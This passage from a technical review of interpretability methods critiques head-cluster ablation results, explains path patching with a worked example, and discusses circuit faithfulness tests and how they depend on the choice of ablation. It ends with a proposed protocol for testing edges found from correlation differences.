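OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On natural text, the groups of heads in OLMoE were unrelated to the known classes. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.006.

Xu suspected that heads might work together differently depending on which experts were active. Xu sorted the passages into four sets by their routing and fitted an Ising model to each. One set, containing 637 passages, had an index of 0.191. When the passages were instead divided into four sets at random, the highest of the four indices averaged 0.085 over ten divisions, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The routing result was 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

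Xu then removed a group of 22 heads found in that set. The loss fell by 0.65 on the set's passages and by 1.25 on the other 1,363 passages, where the group should have mattered less. Removing random sets of heads also lowered the loss, but only by 0.08 and 0.20. The model therefore predicted the text better without the 22 heads, even though the cluster signal had looked strong.

On the 637 passages, the right token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The pass criteria count both as damage. However, the drop in accuracy was typical of random sets, and the loss improved, so the logits of competing tokens must have fallen further. The group still fails, but Xu overstates the result by saying that none of the three measures showed the expected damage.

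The 3.05 also gives little information about these particular heads, because it measures how well a whole grouping matches the known classes, and only two of the 22 heads belong to any class.

### How strong the passes are

With only five random sets, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Using $z$ instead requires estimating a standard deviation from five numbers, and allowing for that raises the one-sided p-value for a $z$ of 1.83 from 0.034 under the normal curve to about 0.085. The four passes are stronger evidence together, because each group raised the loss more than any of its five random sets did. This would happen by chance about once in 1,300 times if the tests were independent and the random sets were fair comparisons.

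The comparisons with random heads may not be entirely fair. In the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group. In the general protocol, they come from the whole model, while both natural-text groups lie in the first four layers. If early heads matter more for any text, that alone could explain some of the damage.

Xu also used known head classes in the selection, first choosing the number of groups that best matched them, then favouring groups whose classified heads belonged to one class. The clustering itself didn't use the classes, but someone studying an unfamiliar task couldn't select groups this way because they wouldn't know the classes.

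A more basic problem with the synthetic OLMo test is that the model continued the pattern correctly in only 1% of passages before any heads were removed. Its loss was 9.47, compared with about 10.8 for spreading the probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Removing five heads raised the loss to 11.33, so the heads do affect the output, but they can't be the circuit for a task the model doesn't perform.

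Xu also clustered and tested on the same passages. Groups found on synthetic and natural text in the same model barely matched (the index was at most 0.15), so the passages largely determine which heads are grouped together. Xu never compared a task with a control either, so passing the test doesn't show that a group belongs to the circuit for one task, because the group may be essential for any text.

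### Why removing heads does not test an edge

Testing an edge between two heads requires changing only what the later head receives from the earlier one. Removing both heads is not enough, because that also hurts performance when they contribute to the answer separately, with neither using the other's output.

Take an invented network in which head A feeds heads B and C, and C also feeds B:

$$C = 0.8A, \qquad B = 0.5A + C, \qquad \text{score} = 3B + 2A$$

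If A is 1 on a task prompt, then C is 0.8, B is 1.3, and the score is 5.9. Setting A to 0 brings the score to 0, but only 1.5 of that loss comes through the edge from A to B. Another 2.0 comes from A's direct effect on the score, and 2.4 comes from A's effect on B through C.

Path patching isolates this last contribution. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification (IOI), it takes four runs:

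1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on an altered prompt and save the output of the sending head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's altered output, while holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what the receiving head would have computed.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to this recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

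In the example, holding C at 0.8 and setting A to 0 gives B a value of 0.8. Restoring A and keeping the new value of B gives a score of 3 × 0.8 + 2 = 4.4, a drop of 1.5. In a transformer, this measurement also includes effects that pass through MLPs between the two heads, because Wang and colleagues let the model recompute those MLPs.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a formal way of stating which paths carry a behaviour. GPT-2 small has about 23 trillion chains from input to output, even counting only attention heads, so testing them all is impractical. Testing single edges is feasible because the first two runs can be reused for every edge. Testing 200 edges on 300 prompts takes about 120,000 runs, compared with 5.7 million for all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

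### Perturbing one head and measuring another

Path patching measures whether an edge affects the answer. To test whether the relation between two heads changes with the task, one can disturb the earlier head in both conditions and compare how the later head responds. Mohapatra and Bassett did this with the graph questions described earlier, in which a model receives the same three facts and must report either a path through B or a direct arrow from A to C.

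They chose three heads and one later location in the residual stream, all at the last token. For each, they found the direction that best separates the two questions and took one standard deviation along it as the unit. They then shifted a head's output two units up and two units down:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{4}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the readings at location $j$ after shifting head $i$ up and down. They call $I_{ij}$ the influence of $i$ on $j$. For head 26.0 in Falcon-H1-1.5B, the influences were:

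| Measured at | Path question | Direct question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 40.4 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| Head 48.4 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Residual stream before layer 52 | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

Besides the changes between heads, the influence on the residual stream falls by about a fifth. These effects are small, since shifting head 26.0 by one standard deviation moves the other locations by less than a twentieth of their own standard deviations. The effects also include every indirect route, because all the components in between keep operating, so a large influence is not evidence of a direct edge.

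Mohapatra and Bassett compared influence with importance, which is how much the correct answer's lead shrinks when they replace a location's activation with its average. For each question, they treated a model's six influences as one vector and its four importances as another. They then measured the angle between the two questions' influence vectors, and between their importance vectors. The angle is 0° if all the values keep the same proportions.

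| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all locations | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

When all locations are included, influence changes more than importance in every model. But the residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance vector, so that vector can hardly turn. In Gemma, the residual stream's importance falls from 8.04 to 3.31 logits, yet the vector turns by only about 4°. When only heads are included, importance turns more than influence in two of the models, and the confidence intervals for all four differences include zero. These results support the claim that influence depends on the task, but not that it changes more than the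 importance of the heads.

A more controlled experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph questions. Mohapatra and Bassett made the same change to one head in two contexts, one where the fact involved could affect the answer and one where it could not. The average squared response of a later head was 1.40 times larger in Gemma and 1.53 times larger in Qwen when the fact could affect the answer.

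Such a change may still have little effect on the answer. In the original versions of both models, adding a vector to early activations made the model answer the other question every time, but restoring any one of the later heads to its previous output undid at most 1.6% of the resulting shift. An experimenter should therefore combine this kind of test with path patching.

### Comparing co-activation edges with causal edges

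*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares a graph based on intervention with the joint-activity graph described earlier, which uses pointwise mutual information (PMI). Kendiukhov removed 120 sparse features of Geneformer, one at a time, and recorded which features in later layers changed. Between 91% and 95% of these affected features, or causal targets, were also targets in the PMI graph, which he takes as validation of both methods.

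But nearly every feature is a PMI target. Each layer has 4,608 features, so we can calculate the overlap that a random set of targets would have:

| Layers | PMI targets | Causal targets | Observed overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The agreement is about what chance would give, but the comparison cannot test whether co-activation predicts causal links, because the two graphs share no source features and so no edge could appear in both. Kendiukhov chose the sources for the causal graph because they had clear biological labels, and those for the PMI graph because they were often active together with other features. A proper test would remove the sources of the PMI edges and check whether their PMI partners change more than other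 features in the same layer.

### Testing a circuit as a whole

Individual edges can all matter without forming a complete circuit. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for a proposed circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60% of prompts.
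- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the output more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The tests were applied to four published circuits, including those for IOI and greater-than, and to two small transformers whose circuits are known because the models were compiled from hand-written programs.

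| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compiled transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit could be removed without reducing the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely its output matches the full model's. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss problems.

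They also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, which is a more realistic standard for edges chosen by correlation. A circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 to support the conclusion, at a 5% error rate, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. Five random circuits are too few, since a circuit that beats exactly 90% of random ones would beat all five 59% of the time. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four published circuits did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size that shared none of its edges.

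More recently, *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, uses a similar comparison, requiring that a random set with as many edges as the circuit fail to reproduce the behaviour. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, finds no consensus on how to judge whether a circuit is complete or minimal. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

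### The result depends on the ablation

For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered prompts. This anomaly disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. The damage from a knockout therefore depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this problem in detail. To find that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages over three-name prompts. They did this at every token position for heads outside the circuit, and only at positions the circuit doesn't specify for heads inside it. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

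| Change | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use single three-name prompts instead of averages | lower |
| Don't distinguish between token positions | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |

The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. The scores also vary widely across real IOI prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual prompts.

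Some of these choices change what the circuit is supposed to do. One of the compiled transformers has an edge that carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, so by that standard the edge is unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three search methods recovered it perfectly.

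Replacing outputs with their values on matched control prompts is the natural way to test edges found from correlation differences. Subtracting the correlations is meant to cancel whatever the task and control prompts share, and this replacement leaves what they share intact. Setting outputs to zero would test for a larger circuit, including the parts that make the model produce a name at all.

### A test for correlation-difference edges

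An audit checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for, among other things, interventions, held-out data and comparisons with null baselines. For a list of 200 edges from IOI prompts and three-name controls, an experimenter could combine these as follows:

1. Fix the list, then collect 100 new task prompts and 100 matched controls. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that an explanation can look faithful on the prompts used to find it and fail on others.
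2. Drop pairs within a layer. In each remaining pair, the earlier head is the sender.
3. Pick two unselected edges to compare with each selected one. One keeps the sender and uses another receiver from the same layer as the original, and the other keeps the receiver and uses another sender from the same layer as the original. This prevents hubs and influential layers from making the selected edges look better.
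4. Path patch every edge on both sets of prompts. As the replacement, use the sender's average over task and control prompts together, calculated within each template.
5. Compare the damage on the task with the damage on the controls.

The three-name prompts have no right answer, so the logit difference can't measure damage on them. A measure that works on both sets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the patch,

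$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the original and patched probabilities of token $v$. It is 0 if the predictions don't change. With invented values, the possible outcomes for an edge are:

| Damage on task prompts | Damage on controls | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | the model relies on the edge more on the task |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | the model uses the edge on both, and the correlation changed for another reason, such as variance |
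| 0.01 | 0.01 | the model barely uses the edge, and the heads may only share an input |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | the model relies on the edge more on the controls |

Li and Subramani found that removing a whole circuit often damages other tasks as much as the circuit's own task, so measuring damage on that task alone would not distinguish the first two rows.

To test the list as a whole, the experimenter subtracts each edge's damage on the controls from its damage on the task and averages the differences over the 200 edges. Randomly reassigning the label "selected" within each group of three edges gives the null distribution without further runs of the model. The experimenter should also patch all the selected edges at once, because if several edges carry the same information, patching them may do little damage one at a time but a lot together.

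Adding prompts until an edge looks convincing raises the error rate of an ordinary test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the experimenter stops.

Testing a random sample of unselected pairs gives an estimate of how many edges the method missed, without requiring a reference circuit. Suppose all 200 selected edges join different layers, and 400 pairs are drawn at random from the other 9,304 cross-layer pairs. If intervening does much more damage on the task than on the controls for 8 of the 400, or 2%, then the method has missed roughly 186 edges.
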